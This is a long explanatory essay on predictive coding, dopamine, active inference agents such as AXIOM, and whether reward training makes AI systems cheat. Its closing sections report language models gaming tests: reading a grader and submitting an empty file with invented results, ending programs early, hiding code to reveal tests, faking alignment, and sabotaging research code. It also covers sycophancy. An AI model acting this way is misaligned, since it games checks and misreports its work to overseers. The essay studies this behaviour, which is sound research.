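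In 2012 Georg Keller, Tobias Bonhoeffer and Mark Hübener put mice on a treadmill facing a virtual corridor that moved past them as they ran. When the researchers briefly froze the corridor while a mouse was running, some neurons in its primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, fired strongly. These neurons responded less when the same pause occurred in a recording that the mouse's running did not control. One would expect this difference if the mouse predicts how running will change what it sees.

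Other tests use sequences of pictures. A new picture after many copies of an old one usually causes a strong response, but this is weak evidence of prediction. Neurons respond less to a repeated picture, which is called adaptation, so a new one would cause a stronger response even in a brain that predicted nothing. To avoid this problem, Selina Solomon, Adam Kohn and colleagues showed macaques and people pictures in a fixed order on most trials and changed the order on a few, in a 2021 study. The responses to expected and unexpected pictures were nearly identical in two areas of the monkeys' visual cortex and in scalp recordings from the people.

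In *Stimulus history, not expectation, drives sensory prediction errors in mammalian cortex* (2024), Jacob Westerberg, André Bastos and colleagues report a similar result in mice and monkeys. The animals got used to seeing the same pattern three times and then a different one. Occasionally, the researchers showed the first pattern a fourth time, which was unexpected, but the neurons had already adapted to that pattern. The researchers found an error response in higher areas but little sign of one in early visual areas. In predictive coding, errors should arise at the lower levels too and travel upwards.

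Shohei Furutachi, Sonja Hofer and colleagues (2024) had mice run through a virtual corridor and learn which striped pattern came next. An unexpected pattern produced a larger response than usual in the primary visual cortex, mainly in the neurons that already preferred that pattern. The brain seemed to amplify the unexpected picture, whereas the error units in Rao and Ballard's model subtract the expected picture from the actual one.

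In both experiments with a positive result, the mice were running through the scene, so perhaps visual cortex signals errors mainly when an animal's own movements are involved. Expectation affects early vision under some conditions, but these results don't establish a general scheme in which every layer subtracts predictions and passes the remainder to the next layer up. Even evidence for such a scheme would only concern how the brain processes its inputs, and would leave open what it acts to achieve.

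### Dopamine and two ways to read it

The brain's best-known prediction error is about reward. Wolfram Schultz recorded from dopamine neurons in the midbrains of monkeys while they received drops of juice. An unexpected drop caused a burst of firing. Once a monkey had learned that a light came before the juice, the burst followed the light, and the juice caused no change. If the juice did not arrive, firing fell below its usual rate at the time the juice was due.

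In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that this is how the reward prediction error $\delta$ behaves in reinforcement learning. If the juice is worth 1, the light raises the monkey's expected reward from 0 to 1, so the error is +1. When the juice then arrives as expected, the error is 0. If there is no juice, the error is −1.

Elizabeth Steinberg, Patricia Janak and colleagues showed in 2013 that dopamine can cause learning as well as accompany it. They taught rats that a sound predicted sugar water, then added a visual cue to the sound. Rats normally learn little about the added cue, because the sound already predicts the sugar water and leaves no prediction error to learn from. When the researchers activated the rats' dopamine neurons as the sugar water arrived, the rats learned about the visual cue.

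Supporters of active inference interpret the same signal as confidence. In *The feeling of grip*, Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2017) describe the idea that an agent tracks the precision of its plans, meaning how sure it is that they will lead to the outcomes it prefers. Friston and colleagues found that simulated changes in this precision closely resemble the activity of dopamine systems. When precision is included, the agent chooses each plan with a probability proportional to $e^{-\beta G}$, where $\beta$ is the precision. A precision of 1 gives the earlier formula, under which the cleaning robot scrubbed the spilled coffee 89% of the time. It would scrub nearly 99% of the time with a precision of 2, and only 63% with a precision of 0.25.

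This reading also fits Schultz's monkeys. The light makes a monkey more confident that it will get juice, the juice confirms what it believed, and a missing drop lowers its confidence. *Dopamine, reward learning, and active inference* (Thomas FitzGerald, Raymond Dolan and Friston, 2015) uses a simulation to address two findings that are hard to reconcile. Animals depleted of dopamine perform tasks badly but can still learn, yet stimulating dopamine neurons can teach an animal as a reward would. In the simulation, removing dopamine made the agent's choices less sensitive to outcomes but left its learning intact. Simulated stimulation made the agent infer that a good outcome had occurred when it had not, and the agent learned from this false inference.

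Some experiments suggest that dopamine carries more than a reward prediction error. Yuji Takahashi, Geoffrey Schoenbaum and colleagues (2017) gave rats vanilla milk when they expected chocolate, or the reverse. The rats valued the two flavours equally, but their dopamine neurons still responded to the switch. This is hard to explain if dopamine signals only whether a reward is better or worse than expected, but it doesn't show that dopamine signals confidence in plans. In 2022, Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues proposed a third explanation, that dopamine helps an animal work out which earlier events caused a reward.

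The confidence reading still needs something that plays the role of reward, because the light makes an agent more confident only if juice is among its preferred outcomes. On either reading, therefore, dopamine is poor evidence that the brain lacks the kind of goals that designers must specify for AI.

### What addiction does to the signal

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to deliver electric current to certain parts of their brains. Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy later gave rats only one hour a day in which they could press one lever for food or another for brain stimulation. Some rats spent so much of the hour on stimulation that they starved.

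David Redish explained in 2004 how a drug could do something similar to a reinforcement learner. When a rat learns to press a lever for food, the prediction error shrinks as the rat comes to expect the food, and the estimated value of pressing stops rising. Cocaine raises dopamine directly. Redish assumed that it therefore adds an amount $D$ to the error that no expectation can cancel:

$$\delta = \max\big(r + \gamma V(s') - V(s) + D,\; D\big).$$

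If $D$ is 0.5 and the learner moves its estimate by a tenth of the error each time, every dose raises the estimated value of taking the drug by at least 0.05. After 1,000 doses that estimate is at least 50, whereas the estimate for food worth 1 can never rise far above 1.

The model was too simple. If cocaine always produced an error, rats would learn about an added cue even when another cue already predicted the drug, as Steinberg's rats did under stimulation. Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this in 2007 and found that the earlier cue prevented learning about the new one, as it does with food. Rats can apparently come to expect cocaine fully, so addiction must involve something besides a persistent prediction error.

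Addiction resembles sensor tampering, as in the heroin example, except that evolution takes the place of the designer. Interpreting dopamine as a signal of confidence rather than reward doesn't prevent this, since FitzGerald's simulated agent learned from an outcome that never happened. Still, most people who try these drugs don't become dependent. In an American survey from the early 1990s, about 17% of those who had ever tried cocaine, and 23% of those who had tried heroin, had become dependent on it. People are often protected by knowing what a drug would do to them and by caring about other things. A designer might try to copy those protections, but neither requires a brain that minimises prediction error.

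### Pleasure as falling error

A theory that uses only predictions also has to explain why anything feels good. Van de Cruys (2017), in *Affective Value in the Predictive Mind*, describes rewards as states that an organism expects to be in, such as having enough glucose in its blood. On this view, a state is rewarding because the animal expects to visit it, rather than being visited often because it is rewarding. This implies that habits should be highly rewarding, since they are so predictable, but Van de Cruys admits that people get no tremendous pleasure from them, although they may feel uneasy when they can't perform them.

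His solution is that feelings track *changes* in prediction error. A falling error feels good and a rising one feels bad, so someone whose error is low and steady feels little either way. Kiverstein and colleagues compare the rate at which error falls to speed, and say that people feel good when error falls faster than they expected. For example, someone who finds it easy to chat with a stranger in a new language feels pleased, while someone on crutches who can't get around as fast as usual feels frustrated.

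This would explain why people choose to be puzzled. Suppose a crossword raises a solver's prediction error from 2 to 10, and solving it brings the error back to 2. She expected the rise when she opened the newspaper, so it doesn't reduce her pleasure. If she expected the error to fall by 4 in the next twenty minutes and it falls by 8, she enjoys the extra fall of 4. If pleasure depended only on the change in error, the rise would cancel the fall and the puzzle would bring no net pleasure. Once she has improved enough to expect a fall of 8, the same sort of puzzle stops being fun and she looks for a harder one.

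According to Kiverstein and colleagues, these feelings also help set precision. The agent should trust its current plan when error is falling quickly and explore when error keeps rising despite its efforts. They argue that the earlier accounts of exploration based on information gain explained why curiosity is useful but not why it is enjoyable.

The account closely resembles reinforcement learning. If a fall in sensory prediction error counts as the reward, doing better than expected is a positive reward prediction error. Gershman's agent that seeks better-than-expected outcomes gets bored with mastered tasks for the same reason as the crossword solver. Evidence about mood doesn't easily separate the two theories. In a 2014 study by Robb Rutledge, Dolan and colleagues, people who gambled for small sums were happier when they had recently won more than they expected, and their total winnings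 mattered much less. This supports the account's claim about expectations, but the players' expectations were about money rather than sensory prediction error.

An agent built on this principle could also cheat by taking on problems it had wrongly rated as hard, or by creating disorder that it could clear up faster than it expected, like the office robot that makes messes in order to clean them. Miller, Kiverstein and Rietveld themselves applied the theory to addiction in *Embodying addiction* (2020), arguing that a drug gives its user the illusion of coping well with the world while the user is coping worse.

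### How much the free energy principle predicts

Active inference can accommodate dopamine, addiction and curiosity, but so can its rivals. In the review *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019), Gershman tried to separate the principle's distinctive predictions from those it shares with older theories. If an agent can represent any belief, minimising variational free energy is the same as applying Bayes' rule. Evidence that people combine information from their senses in a Bayesian way therefore supports the principle and other Bayesian theories of the brain equally. Predictive coding follows from the principle only with extra assumptions about how the brain approximates its beliefs, so experiments on predictive coding in visual cortex test those assumptions along with the principle.

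As in the dark-room debate, supporters can reply that experiments should test specific models built from the principle, such as the model in which dopamine represents confidence. This is fair, but a model's success is then only weak evidence for the principle, because its failure would not have refuted the principle. A useful test would need a result that a theory of reward did not also predict.

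### Neurons that learned to play Pong

Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) reasoned in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* that if neurons act to avoid unpredictable input, it should be possible to train them simply by following their mistakes with noise. Most of the team worked at or with Cortical Labs, a company in Melbourne, and Friston was an author.

Researchers grew cortical neurons from mouse embryos or human stem cells on a chip covered with electrodes. Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position in a simplified game of Pong. The ball's height determined which electrode pulsed, and the pulse rate rose from 4 to 40 per second as the ball approached the paddle. Activity in two groups of regions elsewhere on the chip moved the paddle up or down. After a hit, all eight electrodes pulsed together for a tenth of a second. After a miss, they delivered four seconds of pulses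 at random places and times, followed by a four-second pause, and the ball restarted in a random direction.

The main comparison covered 399 sessions of twenty minutes. The controls were chips with no cells, neurons that moved the paddle but received no information about the game, and a simulated paddle driven by noise. Only the neurons that played with feedback had longer rallies in the last fifteen minutes than in the first five, and in that later period they beat every control. Kidney cells, which aren't electrically active, showed no learning either.

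The improvement was moderate. Kagan and colleagues report t-values of 10.44 for 138 sessions with human cells and 6.15 for 101 sessions with mouse cells. If these are treated as paired comparisons, the average gains in rally length were 0.89 and 0.61 times the standard deviation of the change. If the changes were normally distributed, about 81% of the human-cell sessions and 73% of the mouse-cell sessions improved, compared with 50% expected without learning. The sessions came from only 11 human and 9 mouse cultures, so they were not independent, and the paper's extremely small p-values overstate the certainty. The human cells also began worse than the empty chips, which made it easier for them to improve.

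A second experiment varied the feedback over 486 sessions.

| Condition | After a miss | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | Random pulses, then a restart | Rallies lengthened during the session |
| Silent | No pulses for the same time, then a restart | No significant improvement, but better than no feedback by the end |
| No feedback | The ball bounces and play continues | No improvement |

Kagan and colleagues suggest that the silent condition falls in the middle because a restart in a random direction is itself somewhat unpredictable. The cultures did not reliably keep what they had learned and seemed to start learning again in each session.

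### Predictable input as a reward

The experiment comes closest to a test of learning without a reward. The dish contained neither food nor a body to feed, and cortical tissue doesn't contain the midbrain's dopamine neurons. In Monash University's *Brain cells in a dish learn to play Pong*, Friston says the cultures "have no sense of reward and punishment". *Structural Plasticity as Active Inference* (2025), which proposes a neural-network design based on the theory, calls the result powerful evidence that the free energy principle can drive learning in living tissue.

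Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* describes the same feedback as reward and punishment, with order as the reward and chaos as the punishment. Psychologists often define a reward as any consequence that makes the preceding behaviour more frequent, and predictable pulses fit that definition if they caused the improvement. A programmer could train a reinforcement learner to play in the same way by giving it +1 for the orderly pulses and −1 for the random ones. The source of the preference would be new, because the experimenters would have used the neurons' existing tendency to avoid noise.

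Even so, the experimenters decided which events would lead to predictable stimulation and which to unpredictable stimulation. The theory implies that if a software fault had registered hits whenever the paddle sat in a corner, the neurons would have learned to leave it there. This would effectively be reward hacking, because the neurons would have reduced their surprise without playing Pong.

It is also uncertain whether predictability caused the learning. The stimulation after a miss had twice the voltage of the stimulation after a hit (150 millivolts against 75), came at 5 pulses per second instead of 100, and lasted forty times as long. Any of these differences might have changed the connections between neurons. Kagan and colleagues mention that rapid stimulation can strengthen connections and that the random pulses may have disrupted unhelpful ones. They also found that the neurons' own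 activity became more disordered after silence than after random pulses, and they call their results supportive but "not conclusive".

An older explanation, that neurons simply repeat whatever makes stimulation stop, fits these results less well. In 2001 Goded Shahaf and Shimon Marom trained cultured networks by switching off stimulation as soon as the neurons gave the desired response. If the explanation were right, neurons in the silent condition, where stimulation stopped after a miss, should have learned to miss, but they did better than neurons given no feedback.

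A cleaner experiment would give two groups of neurons pulses of the same strength, rate and length after each miss, at random for one group and in a fixed pattern for the other. If only the random group learned, the difference in predictability would be the likely reason. The experimenters could then test whether neurons learn to miss when random pulses follow hits and fixed patterns follow misses. No laboratory appears to have published this comparison.

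A positive result would still raise a problem for active inference. Its supporters answer the dark-room problem by measuring surprise against what an organism prefers or has evolved to expect. The Pong experiment relied on input that was surprising only because it was unpredictable. If neurons avoid all such input, the result supports the simple version of the theory, which is the version that faces the dark-room problem. If they avoid it because it violates their preferences, supporters would need to explain what cultured neurons prefer.

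### Criticism and follow-up

Much of the public criticism was about the paper's wording. Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023) objected to how it described its results in a letter with thirty authors, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*. Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had used "sentience" in a narrow technical sense, and suggested that future papers include glossaries. They accepted that the original paper's introduction had left out some earlier work. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre in 2022 said the findings were interesting but described them as "simple" circuit responses.

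Researchers had been connecting cultured neurons to simulated worlds for years. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* describes Steve Potter's simulated animals and Thomas DeMarse's cultures that learned to keep a simulated aircraft level. According to another review, *The technology, opportunities, and challenges of Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, the early studies of goal-directed behaviour were not robust or detailed enough to establish learning.

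The Melbourne group has since compared its cultures with three standard reinforcement learning algorithms in *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025). When the algorithms had 70 rallies of training, about as many as a culture plays in twenty minutes, the cultures achieved longer rallies than all three, but every algorithm overtook them after tens of thousands of rallies. This suggests that neurons learn from fewer examples, but the comparison cannot show why, because living cells and artificial networks differ in far more than their objectives. The experiment also reused the original feedback, so the effects of predictability still could not be separated from those of voltage and duration.

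In 2026 Cortical Labs showed 200,000 human neurons playing the shooting game Doom. *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence* (Buntz, 2026) reports that a standard reinforcement learner, running on an ordinary computer with its own reward, turned the neurons' activity into moves. Sean Cole, who wrote the code, warned that this software tended to start making the decisions itself. *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud* (Buntz, 2026) describes a test of this warning without living cells. In the main set of runs, the software passed a modest score in 27% of episodes when it received a structured signal in place of the neurons' activity, compared with 7% when it received noise and 8% when it received nothing. The software therefore needs a useful signal, but runs without neurons can't show whether neurons learn to supply one. The Doom system is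 also a weaker test of reward-free learning than the Pong experiment, because it includes a conventional reward.

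## Robots and game-playing systems built on active inference

Like the Doom system, AXIOM relies on a conventional reward. It is a game-playing agent from VERSES, the company Kiefer is affiliated with. The paper *AXIOM* (Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues, 2025) presents it as an active-inference agent that learns simple video games within 10,000 moves. Capability matters here because we can't learn whether an agent would use a loophole if it is too weak to find one.

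### How AXIOM learns a game

AXIOM assumes that the world consists of objects that move in simple ways and affect each other mainly when they are close. In each frame of a game, it groups pixels into objects by colour and position, then sorts the objects into types by colour and shape. It explains their movements with a set of simple patterns, such as falling or bouncing. It learns to predict which pattern an object will follow next and what reward will come, based on the object's position and speed, the nearest other object and the player's last action.

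One of the games, Impact, is a version of Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. When the ball gets past the paddle, AXIOM loses a point and records the event, including where the ball was. Every 500 frames, it tries merging similar records and keeps the merged version if the simpler model predicts rewards and movements at least as well. AXIOM can therefore learn, without a neural network, the general rule that it loses a point when the ball is at the bottom of the screen.

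AXIOM treats the reward as one more thing to predict. To choose a move, it simulates 512 sequences of 32 moves, three times each. It scores each sequence by adding the predicted rewards and 0.1 times the expected information gain, with a small discount on later steps, and takes the first move of the best sequence. One point of reward therefore counts as much as 10 nats of information. The paper's printed formula for expected free energy subtracts the information gain from the value of the reward, but the planning procedure adds it.

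Without the information term, AXIOM would be an ordinary reward maximiser that plans with a learned model. Heins and colleagues also tested that version, so their results are useful for comparing the two objectives.

### Scores

The other two agents in the comparison were reinforcement learners. BBF learns the value of each move without modelling the game, while Google DeepMind's DreamerV3 learns a model of the game and trains inside it. Ten agents of each kind played each game for 10,000 moves, usually gaining a point for a success and losing one for a failure. These are the average total scores for seven of the ten games:

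| Game | AXIOM | AXIOM without information gain | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt (collect items, avoid obstacles) | 206 | 216 | 4 | 6 |
| Gold (collect coins, avoid dogs) | 190 | 207 | −26 | −21 |
| Impact (break bricks) | 189 | 181 | 122 | 168 |
| Explode (catch bombs) | 180 | 190 | 101 | 35 |
| Bounce (Pong) | 27 | 8 | −1 | 14 |
| Drive (avoid other cars) | −49 | −32 | −37 | −45 |
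| Cross (cross a busy road) | −68 | −7 | −48 | −27 |

AXIOM beat both reinforcement learners in six of the ten games, tied with the better one in two, and came last in Drive and Cross, though the paper's text describes it as better or "on par" in every game. Its main advantage is fast learning. With 100,000 moves, BBF scored about as well on Hunt as AXIOM had with 10,000. On Gold, both reinforcement learners improved with the extra moves but stayed below AXIOM.

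The games suit AXIOM well. The team that built AXIOM also designed the games, using plain single-coloured shapes. AXIOM is built on the assumption that scenes consist of objects, so it should pick out such shapes easily. Heins and colleagues acknowledge that they engineered AXIOM's assumptions by hand, and that an agent would need to discover its own before it could handle more complex games such as Minecraft.

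VERSES (2025), a listed company, made stronger claims about its own product in a press release, saying AXIOM was up to 60% better than DreamerV3, 97% more efficient and 39 times faster to learn. VERSES also said that a third party had validated the benchmark. Soothsayer Analytics (2025) assessed AXIOM's theory and performance and its comparison with DreamerV3, in a report that VERSES hosts on its website. Replication on games that VERSES did not design would be stronger evidence, and other researchers could attempt it because AXIOM's code is public.

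Comparing the two versions of AXIOM is more informative about the objective, because both use the same model. Removing the information gain, which leaves a reward maximiser, raised the average score in eight of the ten games, although many of the differences were small compared with the variation between agents. AXIOM's lead over the reinforcement learners therefore seems to come from its model of objects rather than its objective.

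### The agent that stopped crossing the road

In Cross, the player gains a point for reaching the top of the screen, and loses one and returns to the bottom if a car hits it. The full version of AXIOM did badly because it expected to learn a lot from collisions and so kept having them. This counts against Wen's claim that active-inference agents are naturally cautious, because the part of the objective that distinguishes active inference from reward maximisation made the agent more reckless. A robot that sought collisions for the same reason could injure someone.

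The way AXIOM stores its experience made the problem worse. It merged its records of moving up safely into one familiar event with little left to learn, while collisions with different cars still seemed informative. With merging switched off, each new position on the road counted as something to learn about, and the average score improved from −68 to −34.

The version without information gain stopped trying to cross after its first few collisions, and its score of −7 was the best of any version or rival. Heins and colleagues describe this as a loss of exploration, which seems right, since an agent that learned to cross safely would have scored much higher. The behaviour is at most a borderline case of reward hacking, but anyone who saw only the scores would conclude that this agent was the best at crossing the road.

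### Robots

In *Mobile Manipulation with Active Inference for Long-Horizon Rearrangement Tasks*, Pezzato, Çatal and colleagues (2025), also from VERSES, tested a simulated robot on household tasks from the Habitat benchmark. A high-level active-inference model chooses among skills, and a second active-inference controller moves the whole body to carry them out. They report that the robot outperformed the best existing methods on all three long tasks, could recover from failures, and needed no training beforehand. VERSES also advertises its success "without Pre-training" on its *Active Inference Research* page. Skipping training saves a great deal of data, but the designers have to supply more of the knowledge that the robot would otherwise learn.

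*Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference With a Temporally Hierarchical World Model* (2025) applies deep active inference to a physical robot. Deep active inference works only as well as its model of the world, and it usually needs too much computation for a robot to plan in real time. The system learns its model from data that people collected by operating the robot, and it plans with more abstract states and actions so that it has fewer possibilities to consider. The experiments tested whether this would reduce the computation enough for the robot to handle several objects and explore when it was uncertain.

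De Vries made the broadest case for such robots in 2026. He begins with robot football, where he thinks a team of toddlers would probably beat the world-champion humanoid robots. He argues that a robot has to cope with deadlines, patchy sensor data, a draining battery and objects that come and go, and that designers cannot plan for every combination. He proposes dividing the agent's calculations among many small units, each of which updates only when its inputs change. The robot can then interrupt the process at any moment and act on its current beliefs. He sketches a football team built this way, in which a player whose view of the ball is blocked moves to see it better. But he presents no benchmark results and calls the engineering case "largely unvalidated".

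This design could discourage an agent from disabling its own sensors. When a sensor stops working, the agent's beliefs about whatever it measured drift back towards what it would expect without the sensor. If the cleaning robot worked this way and wanted a clean floor, covering its camera would only make it less sure that the floor was clean. A picture of a clean floor could still fool it, because the camera would keep sending normal-looking readings.

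### Whether an agent can doubt its own goal

De Vries argues that a standard reinforcement learner has no principled way to resolve doubts about whether its reward is correct, because the reward lies outside its belief-forming process. In active inference, the agent's preferences are part of the model it reasons with. He adds that designers don't have to invent a new cost function for every task, since the agent always minimises free energy.

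The point about cost functions is weak because "maximise the expected total reward" is also the same instruction for every task. Either way, somebody has to specify the goal, and de Vries assumes for most of his account that the designer specifies the preferences.

Suppose a cleaning robot is 50/50 on whether its owner wants a clean floor or only a clean camera image, perhaps for a sales brochure. The camera then reads "dirty". That reading is equally probable in both cases, because the owner's wishes do not change the floor. Bayes' rule therefore leaves the robot at 50/50, however many more readings it takes.

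The robot needs evidence that depends on what the owner wants. Suppose it covers the lens and the owner complains. If an owner who wanted a clean floor would complain 90% of the time, and one who wanted a clean image 10% of the time, the complaint raises the probability that the owner wants a clean floor from 0.5 to 0.9. As with the instruction "stop cleaning", this works only if the designer has given the robot both possible goals and a model of how owners complain. The standard active-inference agent has a fixed set of preferences, which includes neither.

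De Vries also says that agents can learn the parameters of their preferences from experience. Learning preferences this way is different from doubting them. The robot that came to prefer "dirty" in a workshop had learned what usually happened to it, which was no evidence of what its owner wanted.

Reinforcement learners can also usefully represent uncertainty about what their designers want. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design, in which the agent treats the reward its designer wrote as evidence about the reward the designer meant. De Vries acknowledges that Bayesian versions of reinforcement learning represent uncertainty, so his complaint applies only to standard reinforcement learning. A fair comparison would then be with standard active inference, which does not represent uncertainty about its preferences either. AXIOM, for example, can be uncertain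 about when a reward will come, but not about whether the reward was merited.

### Where the goal enters, and what could go wrong

The loopholes in these systems depend on how the designer gives them a goal.

| Form of the goal | Example | Possible loophole |
|---|---|---|
| A reward that the agent observes and learns to predict | AXIOM | Any event that triggers the reward, whether or not the designer intended it; in a robot, tampering with the device that sends the reward |
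| A target image | A robot shown a photograph of a tidy table | Holding the photograph in front of the camera, or hiding the mess where the camera can't see it |
| A hand-written preference about the world | De Vries's football player, which prefers to be in a scoring position | Any situation that the agent's model mistakes for the preferred one |

AXIOM gets its goal from a reward signal, so it is as vulnerable to mistakes in the reward as any reinforcement learner. In 2016 OpenAI reported that a reinforcement learner in a boat-racing game had stopped racing and instead circled a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets for points. There is no reason to expect AXIOM to behave better in such a game, because once it had learned that the targets gave points, its planner would favour action sequences that hit them.

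Target images are a common way to set goals for robots that learn from camera data, because nobody has to describe the task in numbers. But an image shows the scene from only one angle. A robot that compares its camera image with the target pixel by pixel has the same incentive as a cleaning robot with preferences over its sensor readings, which is to get the right readings whether or not the task is done. Comparing abstract features of the two images would make the robot less sensitive to lighting and shadows, though a photograph of a tidy table might produce the same features as a real one.

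For a household task like those of Pezzato and colleagues, a designer can write the goal as a list of where each object should be. This is a preference about the world, so the straightforward way to satisfy it is to move the objects. To recover from failures, a robot must also check whether it has succeeded, and it can only check its own estimate of where the objects are. If it drops a cup behind the sofa but its estimate still places the cup on the table, nothing prompts it to try again.

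### Why a clean record would mean little

Heins and colleagues report nothing that they regard as cheating, though their result on the game Cross comes closest. Even if none of the other systems had ever cheated, that would be weak evidence that they are safe.

AXIOM couldn't tamper with its reward. Each game gave it between two and five actions, such as moving left or jumping, and none of them could alter the code that calculated the score. It also had little time to find flaws in the games. If a loophole in a game with five actions required one particular sequence of eight moves, an agent that moved at random would have less than a 3% chance of finding it in 10,000 moves, because there are 390,625 such sequences. Curiosity might improve those odds, but AXIOM plans only 32 moves ahead, so it would still miss any loophole that took longer to pay off.

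When people show a robot how to move objects, they rarely cover its camera. A robot that learns from these demonstrations therefore has almost no data about what happens when the lens is covered, and it may never evaluate covering it as a possible action. This limitation protects the robot as long as it stays close to what people showed it, but while it does, it can do little that they could not.

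There are also too few trials to show that cheating is rare. If ten agents play a game and none cheats, the true rate of cheating could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Researchers tend to measure success by score, which a successful hack would raise. To catch one, they would need a separate measure of the intended outcome, like the hidden count of watered tomatoes in *AI Safety Gridworlds*.

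AXIOM makes hacks easier to look for because its model consists of objects with readable positions, colours and expected rewards. Heins and colleagues can map where the agent expects to gain or lose points. In Impact, the map shows an expected loss at the bottom of the screen, where the ball gets past the paddle. If an agent had found a way to score without breaking bricks, the map might show an unexpected patch of reward before anyone noticed the hack in the agent's play. A reward maximiser that planned with the same model would produce the same kind of map.

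## Large systems trained on prediction

Language models, unlike AXIOM, can be compared before and after reward training. Most of their training reduces prediction error on text, and a shorter stage of reward training usually follows. If rewards cause cheating, a model should cheat more after this second stage than before it. The comparison is imperfect because reward training also makes a model more capable and gives it practice in acting.

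### What reward training adds

After the first stage, a model can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers usually fine-tune it on example answers, which still trains it to predict text. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model writes its own answers or takes its own actions, and the reward comes from human ratings or automatic checks such as software tests.

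*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared two DeepSeek models that started from the same pretrained network. DeepSeek had trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. The models worked on tasks such as cleaning data or searching logs, where they could take a shortcut instead of solving the task honestly. V3 took a shortcut in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%, with a similar gap in all four kinds of task. One task was to train a classifier and report its accuracy. R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions, found that the script never opened the classifier file, and submitted an empty file with invented results.

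Thaman calls this strong evidence of an association, but not proof that rewards were the cause, because the two models differ in all of their later training. According to DeepSeek's technical report, V3 also went through a stage of reinforcement learning, so it is not a pure predictor. R1-Zero also solved slightly more tasks than V3 (81.2% against 77.8%). But capability alone doesn't explain the cheating, because Claude Opus 4.5 solved the most tasks of the 13 models tested (88.5%) and took no shortcuts on the standard versions. Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning to train Claude, so reward training does not always produce measurable cheating.

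On harder versions of the tasks, V3's cheating rate rose to 3.9% and R1-Zero's to 22.3%. R1-Zero cheated about 23 times as often as V3 on the standard tasks, but only about six times as often on the harder ones. A model with little reward training will therefore also take shortcuts when a task is hard enough to do honestly. Thaman also closed loopholes, for example by hiding the grader's files and checking each step, and the average rate across all the models fell from 6.5% to 0.8% without any change to their training.

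In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to isolating the effect of rewards by following a model through training. They taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat, through either extra documents or instructions. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on programming tasks that they knew it could exploit, taken from Anthropic's real training. The model learned to cheat, for instance by ending a program early so that its tests appeared to pass. It then began to misbehave in other settings, pretending to share its developers' aims and trying to sabotage research code.

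In this experiment, the model learned about the hacks from text and instructions, and the rewards led it to use them. In one remedy, the researchers kept the rewards the same but told the model during training that cheating was acceptable there. It still cheated, but the misbehaviour no longer spread to other settings. The spread therefore seems to depend partly on how the model interprets cheating, which it probably learned by predicting text.

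Experiments like this are becoming harder to run, because most new models have already had reward training. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) therefore used two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, from before reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers became standard, so that any cheating would come from the experiment's own rewards. A fairer way to compare objectives would be to train one copy of such a model to imitate honest solutions and another on rewards until both solved the same share of tasks, and then count the shortcuts each one took.

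### How much recent models cheat

Models now cheat often enough to interfere with measurements of what they can do. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. The estimate for Sol depends heavily on how METR scores those attempts.

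| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR considers none of these figures robust. It detected cheating by Sol at a higher rate than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest estimate puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges some cheating in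 its own documentation.

Rewarding Sol for its raw scores would train it to cheat more. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so open, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If a later model appeared to cheat less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in artificial machine-learning tasks and judged that seven leading agents had cheated in 57.1% of runs. The agents often submitted results they had recognised as invalid, and prompts about validity lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. Because the tasks were designed to tempt the agents, the rate does not estimate how often they cheat in ordinary work. Neither METR nor *BAITBENCH* compared these models with copies that had no reward training, so their results do not show whether reward training caused the cheating.

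### Flaws that need no reward

Some behaviour that looks like reward hacking appears before any reward training. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models tended to repeat a user's political views back to them, and that models without reward training did this about as much as models with it. People often talk to those who agree with them, so a model trained to predict text may learn to produce agreement. Reward training can then strengthen this tendency.

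Training on prediction can also spread bad behaviour from one setting to another. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. GPT-4o had already been trained with rewards, but this change came from learning to predict the examples. Mia Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of minor cheating, and the models then cheated in new ways.

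A model that learned to predict examples from a reward-trained model like R1-Zero would also learn that model's shortcuts, so a developer who removes the reward still needs to check what the new model is imitating.

### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

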